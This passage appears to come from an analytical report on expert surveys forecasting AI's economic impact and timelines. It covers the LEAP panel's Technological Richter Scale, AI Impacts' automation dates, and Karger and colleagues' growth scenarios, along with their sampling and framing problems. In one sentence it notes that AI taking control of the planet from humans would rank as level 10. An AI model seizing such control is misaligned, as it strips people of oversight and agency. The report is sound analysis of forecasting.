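All the views about AGI and major risks in this table tended to go together. But about 42 percent of respondents rejected AGI as a priority, and more than half of them (23 percent of all respondents) still thought change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution was plausible. Some may have considered AGI a muddled idea, since the survey deliberately let respondents use their own preferred meaning of the term instead of defining it. Others may have thought that ordinary automation would be enough to bring about such change.

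Expecting revolutionary change did not depend on believing in scaling either. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power, and only 17 percent thought that doing this with the techniques of 2022 would practically solve every important problem in their field. Most of those who accepted the Industrial Revolution statement therefore either expected new techniques or thought AI could restructure the economy without solving every language problem. When Michael and colleagues grouped opinions that vary together, the statement fell into a cluster they labeled concern about fast progress, along with worries about misuse and the energy use of large models. It was not a main part of the cluster for enthusiasm about scaling. However, these clusters explain only a small part of the differences between respondents.

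About 62 percent of respondents also thought that funding and jobs in NLP would fall by at least half from their peak within thirty years, and 30 percent thought this would happen within ten. Such a decline and an AI-driven revolution could both happen by 2100. Some respondents explained that NLP might cease to exist as a separate field. The technology's success might also eliminate academic jobs if a few rich companies came to do all the important research.

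The comments on the nuclear-war statement show how differently people can read a comparison with a historical event. Some respondents called it ridiculous because no one would give an AI system the "big red button". Others pictured a faulty warning system making a small mistake during a tense standoff. Still others thought nuclear war was far too extreme a comparison but would have agreed to a milder one, so the 36 percent probably understates how many were worried. People probably also have very different ideas of what a second Industrial Revolution would be. LEAP later asked its panel a much more specific question, the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

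All of this describes opinion in mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out. In 2023, Michael and colleagues suggested that views might already have changed, because newer models had improved through both further scaling and new techniques.

### A panel that answers in probabilities

A question that asks for a probability avoids the trouble with "plausibly". Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that studies predictions, sends to the same people about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. They wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult, and built lists for four groups:

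- *Computer scientists* who are highly cited or wrote top-rated papers at the leading AI conferences. The team sorted the most-cited authors by age so that older researchers would not crowd out younger ones.
- *Economists* who study AI and new technology, along with members of a standing panel of prominent US economists.
- *Industry staff* who contributed to leading AI models or work at AI companies that have raised a lot of money.
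- *Policy researchers* at institutions such as Brookings and RAND.

The team also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI and let invitees recommend others.

The lists grew to about 4,000 names. 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions. Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year.

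Fewer than one in ten of the experts on the lists took part, so LEAP could have the same problem as the metasurvey. But Murphy and colleagues had collected information about the people they invited, so they could compare them with those who responded. Of the respondents, 28 percent had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14 percent of invitees. Employees of top AI laboratories made up 8 percent of respondents but 18 percent of invitees. The team gave underrepresented groups more weight until the panel resembled the invited group in age, experience, education and several other traits, and the main results hardly changed. However, weighting can only correct for measured traits. An economist who considers long-range AI forecasts a waste of time is unlikely to sign up for a year of them, and none of the listed traits would identify that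 person.

The mix of professions seems to matter less. Murphy and colleagues compared the expert groups in pairs on questions about AI progress, and 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. The sample is too small to detect modest differences, but the results probably don't depend much on the large share of policy researchers.

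Most of LEAP's questions come with detailed rules for deciding which answer turned out to be right, and the panel can earn prizes for accuracy. Even with careful rules, the results can still be misread. One question asked what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 when the time came. The report first presented these metapredictions as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticized how the question framed the options. The Forecasting Research Institute revised both the report and its *Introducing LEAP* after critics pointed out the confusion between predicting answers and predicting events. The question that mentions the Industrial Revolution doesn't have this flaw, because it asks for probabilities directly.

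### The Technological Richter Scale

That question uses a scale from the forecaster Nate Silver's book *On the Edge* (2024). Silver modeled it on the Richter scale for earthquakes, and the blogger thezvi, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, quotes the definitions of all ten levels. Each level represents about ten times the impact of the one below and is about a tenth as common. Level 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower, and level 4 is an invention that somebody will pay for. LEAP left out the bottom four levels and asked how likely AI was to reach each of the others by the end of 2040:

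| Level | Technology of the … | LEAP's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | month | a leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | year | the VCR |
| 7 | decade | credit cards, social media |
| 8 | century | electricity, automobiles |
| 9 | millennium | agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | (an epoch-defining event) | the rise of humans |

In the passage that thezvi quotes, Silver's examples for level 9 are fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press and nuclear weapons. LEAP added the Industrial Revolution, which is reasonable but changes the comparison, because Silver's scale ranks single technologies and the Industrial Revolution was not one. Steam alone might belong at level 8, since its effect on productivity was late and modest.

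Silver's other examples make it hard to say what level 9 implies for the economy. Gutenberg was printing books by the 1450s, yet on Crafts and Mills's figures British income per person hardly grew for the next 200 years. Silver includes nuclear weapons because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity, though he admits that their effect on daily life isn't obvious. A panelist who expects AI to be as dangerous as nuclear weapons but not to raise GDP could therefore reasonably choose level 9.

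LEAP will never score the answers to this question because it considers the question "inherently subjective". It offers $200 awards for the ten most thoughtful explanations in that survey instead of prizes for accuracy. This is unfortunate, because Murphy and colleagues set up LEAP to replace vague claims about AI with forecasts that can turn out to be wrong.

### The answers in 2025 and 2026

LEAP first asked the question in the summer of 2025 and repeated it between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The results of the repeat appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The table shows average probabilities, with some cells worked out by subtraction:

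| AI's impact by 2040 | Experts, 2025 | Public, 2025 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 7 or below | 37% | 57% | 30% | 34.5% |
| Level 8 (electricity) | 31% | 21% | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9 or 10 (at least the Industrial Revolution) | 32% | 22% | 35% | 31.5% |

The experts' 35 percent in 2026 consists of 24 percent for level 9 and 11 percent for level 10. Superforecasters gave 23 and 8.5 percent. A technology of the millennium should arrive about once in a thousand years, so the chance of one arriving in a random fifteen-year period is about 1.5 percent. The experts' 35 percent is more than twenty times as high. Even so, they think AI will probably not match the Industrial Revolution by 2040, and they consider electricity's level the most likely outcome.

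The averages for 2025 and 2026 come from somewhat different people, since panelists drop out and others join. About 23 percent fewer experts completed the second monthly survey than the first. Comparing only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the question both times is therefore safer. In this group, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among members of the public who answered twice, the average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

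Individual opinions changed more than these averages suggest, because many of the changes cancelled out. Over nine months, 15 percent of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, 11 percent lowered it by more than a full level, and 74 percent stayed within one level. The net movement was upward, mostly to level 8. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38 to 53 percent. Among superforecasters, the most common top choice moved from level 7 in 2025, with 38 percent, to level 8 in 2026, with 43 percent. Overall, the panel became more confident that AI would be as important as electricity, but only slightly more confident that it would match the Industrial Revolution.

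The blogger thezvi finds it hard to imagine AI reaching level 9 and stopping there. On this view, AI that goes much beyond electricity's level would soon lead to AI smarter than people, which would be level 10. The LEAP experts give level 9 more than twice the probability of level 10, so they evidently disagree, though the deadline could explain part of the difference. Someone who expects level 9 in 2038 and level 10 in 2045 would have to answer 9.

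### The reasons panelists gave

Many panelists with high forecasts argued that intelligence differs from every earlier technology because it can improve itself. One wrote that AI will modify AI, so fifteen years is a very long time. Another compared AI to the shift that steam and machinery brought about. This expert reasoned that industrialization helped bring about capitalism, and that a technology that can replace human labor in most fields might force societies into another economic system. Few other panelists specified which aspect of the Industrial Revolution AI would repeat.

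Panelists with low forecasts mostly pointed to bottlenecks. One said that if world shipping suddenly doubled, the Suez and Panama canals would become much bigger obstacles than they are now. In the same way, the parts of the economy that AI can't speed up will hold back the rest, and there may be thousands of them that nobody has noticed yet. Others cited how long earlier technologies had taken. By one panelist's count, the integrated circuit took about 15 years to change electronics, and the internet took 15 years to produce the World Wide Web and another 10 or 15 to change people's lives. Supporters of high forecasts replied that people are adopting AI much faster than that. One skeptic wondered what the average citizen would buy from AI besides better games and cheaper goods, and whether it would bring what people really want, such as better and cheaper health care.

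Panelists also disagreed about what level AI had already reached. Some with low forecasts placed the AI of 2025 at level 5 or 6 and called it an extension of the internet. Many with high forecasts thought it had already reached level 7, and some argued that level 8 was defensible for rich countries because AI was already affecting geopolitics, energy planning and education. If panelists who can see the same AI systems and the same economy differ by two or three levels about the present, some of their disagreement about 2040 must be about how to interpret the scale rather than about AI.

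### Why 73 percent and one third are compatible

The 73 percent is a share of people, and the 32 percent is an average probability. Imagine 100 researchers, of whom 27 give a new Industrial Revolution a 5 percent chance and 73 give it a 42 percent chance. All 73 might well call it plausible. Yet nobody in the group considers it more likely than not, and the average probability is

(27 × 5 + 73 × 42) ÷ 100 ≈ 32 percent.

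Groups with very different forecasts could produce the same 73 percent agreement. If those who agreed put the chance at 5 percent and the rest thought it was impossible, the average forecast would be under 4 percent. The average would be 71 percent if those who agreed put the chance at 90 percent and the rest put it at 20 percent. Agreement that something "could plausibly" happen is therefore almost no evidence of how probable experts think it is, and "73 percent of experts expect a new Industrial Revolution" misreports the metasurvey.

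The deadlines also differ by sixty years. If the chance of reaching level 9 is the same every year, a 32 percent chance over the fifteen years to 2040 implies about 2.5 percent a year, and about 85 percent by 2100. On that assumption, the LEAP forecast is the more aggressive of the two, despite its smaller number. But a constant chance is a crude assumption. If AI falls short of level 9 by 2040, progress may have hit a lasting obstacle, and the chance for later decades should then be lower. Still, under almost any reasonable assumption, a forecaster who gives one chance in three by 2040 should agree that the change could plausibly come by 2100.

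Two further differences partly offset each other. LEAP's condition is easier to meet in that it counts every kind of impact on society, while the metasurvey counts only what follows from the automation of labor. But it is harder to meet in that LEAP asks what AI will have achieved by the deadline, while the metasurvey asks only what AI could lead to. The respondents differ too, since most of the LEAP experts don't work on language technology. Nobody has put both questions to the same group at the same time, so it's unknown how much of the gap comes from the wording and how much from the respondents.

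### What the scale cannot settle

Impact on human society has no unit, so nobody can check a rating of level 9 or verify that each level means ten times as much impact as the last. Taken literally, the experts' rise of 0.2 levels between 2025 and 2026 means that they now expect about 1.6 times as much impact (10 to the power of 0.2), and the superforecasters' rise means about 2.5 times as much, but neither multiple refers to a quantity that anyone can measure.

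People disagree even about the levels of finished technologies. Silver ranks blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, above the microwave oven. thezvi considers this absurd and ran an online poll in which blockchain lost badly to several technologies from the lower level. If informed people still disagree about the microwave oven after decades of use, they are unlikely to agree about AI in 2040. They may also have to judge AI too early, as a panel rating steam power in 1820 would have.

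The scale also measures only the size of a change, not whether it is good. According to Silver, AI that took control of the planet away from humans would count as level 10. The experts' 35 percent for levels 9 and 10 therefore includes futures in which people lose everything as well as those in which they become enormously rich. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that when LEAP asked separately about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years, 57.5 percent of experts and 42 percent of the public expected it to be positive. These answers don't show which outcomes the people who chose levels 9 and 10 had in mind.

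Panelists can choose the same level on the scale while expecting different changes in growth, income or employment. One might choose level 9 because they expect growth of 10 percent a year, and another because they expect AI to replace most office workers while growth stays at 3 percent. If growth in 2040 turned out to be 3 percent, the first would have been wrong and the second might have been right. LEAP could distinguish these views by asking everyone who gives level 9 a substantial probability what they would expect to see in the economic statistics. It already collects growth forecasts in other surveys, so it could also check whether the panelists who expect a technology of the millennium are the ones who expect unusually fast growth.

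## When machine-learning researchers expect work to become automatable

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks machine-learning researchers when they expect work to become automatable, whereas LEAP's Technological Richter Scale rates how much AI will matter, in units that can't be measured. AI Impacts ran nearly the same survey in 2016 (352 researchers), 2022 (738) and 2023 (2,778). The 2023 results appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the researchers answered the survey in October 2023.

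The surveys ask when machines will reach two milestones. These are high-level machine intelligence, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people without human help, and full automation of labor, when such machines could be built for every occupation. The surveys ask respondents to ignore aspects of work where being human is inherently an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

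Both definitions concern only what is feasible, so a forecast of 2047 could be right even if the economy that year looked much as it does today.

### From three answers to a date

Nobody has to answer "2047" for that date to appear in the results. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fit a smooth curve to them. The curve is the cumulative gamma distribution, which gives the probability that the event has happened within *t* years:

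F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

Here *k* sets the curve's shape, θ stretches or compresses it in time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The researchers choose the *k* and θ that minimize the squared differences in probability between the curve and the three answers. They then average everyone's probabilities for each future year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50 percent.

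Suppose there are only two respondents, both invented. Ana gives a 10 percent chance within 3 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 66. Ben gives the same chances for 15, 100 and 332 years. A gamma curve with *k* = 1 fits both almost perfectly and has a simple form. Ana's probability that the machines have *not* arrived halves every 20 years, and Ben's halves every 100:

Ana: F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/20)  Ben: F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/100)

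| Years after the survey | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 7% | 18% |
| 20 | 50% | 13% | 31% |
| 41 | 76% | 25% | 50% |
| 100 | 97% | 50% | 73% |
| 232 | almost 100% | 80% | 90% |

If Ana and Ben answered in 2023, the headline would be "50 percent by 2064", which neither of them believes. Ana thinks the machines will probably be here well before then, and Ben thinks they probably won't be here by then. The early part of the average curve mostly reflects Ana's views, and the late part mostly reflects Ben's.

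Averaging the years people give would be worse than averaging probabilities, because some people answer "never", which the researchers entered as 100 million years in the 2023 data. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the mean answer for an even chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. A single "never" can distort an average of probabilities far less.

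The gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98 percent. When Adamczewski switched to curves that pass through all three points, the overall result hardly changed.

The method of combining individual forecasts matters much more. With averaged probabilities, the chance of full automation doesn't reach 80 percent until 2843, because a large minority of researchers think it very unlikely even in the distant future. For 2080 and 2100, the answers cluster near zero and near certainty. They are therefore much like Ana's and Ben's, and a 50 percent average reflects disagreement among researchers more than the view of a typical one.

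### The dates and how they moved

Grace and colleagues give these results for the three surveys:

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| High-level machine intelligence, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labor, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

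The date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 50 percent date for full automation moved 48 years earlier in the same fourteen months. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the original two gave similar answers to the rest, so the change of sample doesn't explain the shift.

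The dates for the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel, came only one year closer on average, and eleven moved further away. ChatGPT may have persuaded researchers that one system could learn almost everything, which would affect the broad forecasts most. Or researchers may have only a vague idea of dates so far away, so that a small change in mood moves their forecasts by decades. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for full automation had moved 26 years later, while the date for high-level machine intelligence barely changed. Only 97 people answered the full automation question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so some of this movement is probably noise.

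Forecasts differed greatly by where respondents had studied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) found that in the 2016 survey, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. In the 2023 survey, the Asian group still expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else. Seniority and citation counts made no significant difference in either survey. This is a little worrying, because knowledge of AI should ideally matter more than where someone went to college.

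About 15 percent of the researchers who received the 2023 invitation responded, for a reward of $50. The invitation described the topic vaguely so that people with strong views on AI's future would not be especially likely to take part. This seems to have worked, as only 7.6 percent of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. But it also means most of the dates are quick guesses by people who had not studied the question. Industry researchers, who are the most likely to see new systems early, were only 61 percent as common among respondents as among those who didn't respond.

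### Why jobs come seventy years after tasks

A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. The 2023 respondents nevertheless predicted that full automation would come 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, and the gap was even larger in the earlier surveys. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual researcher was being inconsistent. But the researchers were assigned at random, so the two groups should have given similar answers if the questions mean the same thing.

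The forecasts for single occupations have the same problem. In 2023, the 50 percent dates for surgeons and AI researchers were both later than the date for machines doing every task better than people, even though those tasks include surgery and AI research.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. In the paper and their earlier preprint, they suggest several possible reasons, some of which can be checked against other answers in the survey.

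Disruption might explain part of the gap between the forecasts for tasks and jobs, but probably not most of it. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so those asked about jobs may have allowed for wars or other disasters. In Adamczewski's recalculation, the chance of high-level machine intelligence (the tasks question) reaches 80 percent in 2110, the year when the chance of full automation (the jobs question) reaches 50 percent. For disruption alone to explain that difference, researchers would have to see about a three in eight chance that something permanently halts progress. Even that would lower the 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 only to 31 percent, while the chance of full automation by 2051 is just 20 percent.

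When they tested the questions, Grace and colleagues got the impression that people might picture physical work when they think of jobs but not when they think of tasks. However, the researchers surveyed don't seem to have considered manual work the main obstacle to automation. Asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, they most often chose ones in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77), health care (56) and management (49). Construction workers and plumbers did not make the top five. The researchers also expected AI to be able to wire a house in 17 years, sooner than it could produce theorems fit for a top mathematics journal.

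Respondents who were asked about full automation had to think of specific jobs first. They gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for a job they named themselves as the one they expected to be automated last. Full automation can't come before the last job is automatable, so anyone who had just written "80 years" for one job had to answer at least 80 to be consistent. People asked about "every task" had no such list, and may have imagined an average task instead of the hardest one. This is the most convincing explanation, partly because the hardest job respondents thought of was so often close to their own.

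Some respondents may have given the date when they expect machines to actually replace workers, despite being told to consider only feasibility. If so, the 2116 date includes part of the delay in adoption that the 2047 date leaves out, which makes it a little closer to a forecast about the economy.

Researchers in the survey also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, which gives a rough third forecast. At a constant pace, the median area would cover the rest in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years forecast for high-level machine intelligence than to the 93 for full automation. Most respondents also thought progress had sped up, which would make 19 years too long. But the result only weakly supports the earlier date, because some of the areas are methods, such as reinforcement learning, and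 it is unclear what human-level performance would mean for them.

Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one and combines the answers with equal weight. Using medians, Adamczewski gets a 20 percent chance that all work will be automatable by 2048, a 50 percent chance by 2073 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Nobody answered this combined question, and Adamczewski has little confidence that medians are better than averages here. The case for combining is that readers will remember only one number anyway, and so far that has mostly been the earlier date, for high-level machine intelligence. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, six gave only that date, one also gave the date for full automation, and 13 gave neither.

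The combined median also doesn't show how widely respondents disagreed. A quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1 percent, and another quarter put it above 60 percent.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Researchers also give different dates depending on which half of the forecast they have to fill in. Half of them received probabilities and supplied the years ("when will there be a 50 percent chance?"). The other half received years and supplied the probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). Someone with a settled opinion would give the same forecast either way. These were the median answers about high-level machine intelligence in 2023:

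| Asked for years | | Asked for probabilities | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years | within 10 years | 10% |
| 50% chance | 20 years | within 20 years | 30% |
| 90% chance | 50 years | within 40 years | 50% |

After the curve-fitting and averaging, the first group's forecast reaches 50 percent in 17 years (2040) and the second group's in 34 (2057). The headline date of 2047 combines the two. The form of the question also changed the answers in 2016 and 2022, and this framing effect appeared in forecasts for single tasks and jobs too. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research about which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

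This effect can't explain why the forecast dates moved closer after 2022, because even the more cautious group's 34 years is shorter than the 37 years that both groups together gave in 2022.

Different wording also makes it hard to compare the series with other surveys. Another team ran a follow-up in 2019 but changed many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable, especially because framing effects are so large.

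### Whether progress would then speed up

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) comes closest to asking about economic transformation in a question about the effects of high-level machine intelligence. It asked researchers to assume that such intelligence will exist and estimate how likely it is to make global technological improvement dramatically faster, for instance ten times as fast. The median estimate among the 298 people who answered was 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty. These medians were the same in 2016 and 2022, although researchers' forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive had changed.

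They were less sure of one popular argument for a fast change: if AI did nearly all research, it would speed up its own development and make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of the 299 people asked, 29 percent thought this argument was likely to be broadly correct, 24 percent gave it about even odds, and 47 percent thought it was unlikely.

It is tempting to multiply the two forecasts. A 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, times an 80 percent chance of a speed-up within thirty years, gives

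0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

or a 40 percent chance of a dramatic speed-up by 2077. The figure is only rough, and the date is the weakest part of it. If full automation of labor is the starting point instead, the same 40 percent applies to 2146.

The calculation also leaves out some ways the speed-up could happen by 2077. High-level machine intelligence might arrive in 2055 and cause the speed-up within ten years. AI could also accelerate research well before it can do every task, since most of the world's tasks have nothing to do with research. Including either possibility would raise the figure. But the 2047 date is for when the machines become feasible, while the speed-up question assumes they exist, so any delay in building them would lower the figure.

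Multiplying group figures can also give the wrong answer because it ignores who holds which views. Suppose one researcher gives a 90 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and another gives 10 percent, and that one of them gives the speed-up 95 percent and the other 65. The averages are 50 and 80 percent, as in the survey. If the researcher who expects the machines early is also the one more confident of a speed-up, the average chance of both is

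(0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.65) ÷ 2 = 46 percent.

If it is the other way round, the average is 34 percent. The survey's 80 percent is also a median, while its 50 percent comes from averaged curves, so their product isn't strictly an average or a median.

"Technological improvement" has no unit either. If it means total factor productivity, which normally grows by about 1 percent a year, a tenfold increase in the rate would bring growth to 10 percent a year. That is more than a repeat of Britain's acceleration would require on either eighteenth-century baseline, but far less than on the medieval one. But a respondent could just as well have pictured ten times as many inventions or scientific papers, and whether these would raise output that much depends on the economic model.

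### Counting the share of tasks

The Industrial Revolution transformed Britain's economy while people continued to do most kinds of work, so high-level machine intelligence is a much higher bar than a transformation on that scale. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) therefore asked about smaller shares of work. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They defined human tasks as all distinct tasks people are currently paid to do, and explained that AI might take over half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer.

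The median respondent thought that AI could feasibly do 21.5 percent of these tasks in 2018, and expected 40 percent by 2023 and 60 percent by 2028. That is a rise of 38.5 percentage points in ten years, while farming's share of British employment took a century to fall by 27 points, though a task can become feasible for AI without any worker changing jobs. The definition also counts distinct tasks rather than hours or wages, so a task that a hundred people perform could count as much as one that ten million perform. Even for 2018, when respondents could in principle have checked their answers, individual estimates ranged from almost none of the tasks to almost all of them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that the figures have "minimal value for quantitative forecasting".

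They also asked when AI would be able to do larger shares of tasks at least as well as a typical person. AI could do this either as a collection of specialized systems or as one broadly capable system:

| Share of paid tasks | Kind of AI | Median years to a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | specialized systems | 10 |
| 90% | specialized systems | 25 |
| 90% | one broad system | 32.5 |
| 99% | specialized systems | 50 |
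| 99% | one broad system | 50 |

These researchers expected the last 9 percent of tasks to take as long to automate as the first 90 percent. If they were right, AI could have changed most work decades before it met the definition of high-level machine intelligence, and the AI Impacts dates would be far too late as forecasts of an industrial-scale change in work. Fifty years from 2018 is 2068, which is reasonably close to the 2016 survey's date for automating every task, 2061, and seventy years before its date for automating every job. This is more evidence that the very late dates come from asking about jobs.

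Forecasts also differed by conference. One of the three was devoted to human-level AI, and its participants expected the more advanced systems in roughly half as many years as the others did and were more certain of their forecasts. Their greater certainty may reflect who attends such a conference more than the prospects for AI.

*The Future of Employment* (2013), a well-known earlier study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, required even less expert input. It estimated how automatable 702 American occupations were, but Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers labeled only 70 of them by hand, each as either automatable or not. They chose occupations where they felt confident of the answer.

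Frey and Osborne used a statistical program to extend these labels to the other occupations. They described every occupation by nine scores from a US government database, which measured things they thought computers were bad at, such as dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. The program learned how these scores related to the 70 labels, then gave each of the 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Jobs that needed little originality or persuasion, like most of those labeled automatable, received high probabilities. Occupations with a probability above 70 percent employed 47 percent of American workers.

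The 47 percent figure is the share of jobs that resemble the ones a few researchers considered automatable in the early 2010s, though many people took it to mean that 47 percent of jobs would disappear. The method doesn't estimate when jobs would be automated, and Frey and Osborne only suggested that it might happen in a decade or two. The result also relies heavily on the nine scores. If AI turned out to be good at originality, the program would have misclassified many occupations, however careful the 70 labels were.

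### What experts expected in 2026

All of these surveys predate the AI systems of the past three years. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon", in reply to a forum post asking for newer data, AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025).

LEAP provides a more recent forecast, from April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that passes two tests:

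- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

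The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI leaves out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't come this century. Including that chance, the probability of AGI is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, and it passes 50 percent in the late 2050s. These figures are again rough, because they multiply two medians. The date also marks when most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, which could be some time after the system goes on sale.

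LEAP's date of 2050 is close to AI Impacts' 2047, but the two forecasts are for different milestones. LEAP's AGI needs no physical skills, may fail at a tenth of the tasks and may cost more than a person. These looser requirements should make it arrive earlier than high-level machine intelligence, so the LEAP experts seem more cautious than the researchers of 2023 were. However, the LEAP group includes many economists and policy researchers, and LEAP requires a product on the market, while AI Impacts requires only that one could be built.

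The cost limit matters most for the economy. An employer has little reason to replace an accountant with a system that does the same work for five times the salary, unless it is much faster or better. AGI as LEAP defines it could therefore arrive in 2050, and most office workers could still keep their jobs until the price fell.

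## Forecasts of growth and employment under different AI scenarios

Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of economic statistics, including US output growth, the share of adults who work, and the share of the country's wealth owned by the richest tenth. Respondents forecast each figure with no assumptions about AI, and again for three levels of AI progress by 2030. Even at the highest level, where machines outperform people at most tasks, the median economist expects the US economy to grow 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, which is slower than it grew in the 1950s and 1960s.

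### Who took part and what they did

Karger and colleagues ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. They contacted 4,866 economists, AI industry staff and AI policy researchers, of whom 147 finished. After removing people who did not meet the criteria, they had 69 economists and 52 AI experts, about 2.5 percent of those contacted. Of the economists, 43 study growth and technology, 24 study AI, and only two came from the list of famous names, which included Nobel laureates. The same questions were also answered by 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

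Experts earned $100 an hour for five to ten hours of work, and superforecasters earned $60 an hour. The survey took eight hours on average, compared with about twenty minutes for the 2022 survey of language researchers. These are therefore probably the most carefully considered forecasts of AI's economic effects so far, though they come from a small group.

Each respondent gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts for growth, participation and wealth, once with no assumption about AI progress and once assuming rapid progress. For slow and moderate progress, they gave only a best guess. Each question appeared beside a chart of past data, which Karger and colleagues concede may have kept forecasts too close to history.

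The team then checked the answers for coherence. For example, a person who expects growth of 2, 3 and 4 percent in the three scenarios can't consistently expect 5 percent overall, because one of the three has to be the best match. The team also flagged surprising answers, such as growth above 30 percent, or an effect of AI opposite to the one more than 85 percent of respondents expected. They emailed the experts and superforecasters who had given either kind of answer and invited them to revise it, but told them they didn't have to. They discarded an answer only if it was still incoherent.

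Emails like these could lead people with unusual forecasts to move closer to the rest of the group, but the overall effect was small. The superforecasters' growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent, and the economists' forecast stayed at 3.5 percent.

Reweighting the responses had a larger effect. Only 26 percent of the participating economists had more than twenty years of experience, compared with 57 percent of those invited, and only 35 percent were in North America, compared with 55 percent. Karger and colleagues gave economists from underrepresented groups more weight, up to 13 times that of the least-weighted participant. This lowered the economists' growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress from 4.0 to 3.5 percent. It also lowered their forecast of labor force participation in 2050 from 58 to 55 percent, so three points of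 the predicted decline come from the weights. The team considers these changes minor compared with the forecasters' own uncertainty.

### Three versions of 2030

The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | reviews the literature like a capable PhD student | runs labs, with human assistants, that improve solar cells | does years of research in days, weeks or months |
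| Freelance software jobs | half of those that take a person a day | almost all that take up to five days | better than any human freelancer |
| Writing | respectable short stories | novels that a publisher could release after normal editing | novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | load one in any US home as fast as most people | also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

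The groups gave these average probabilities:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

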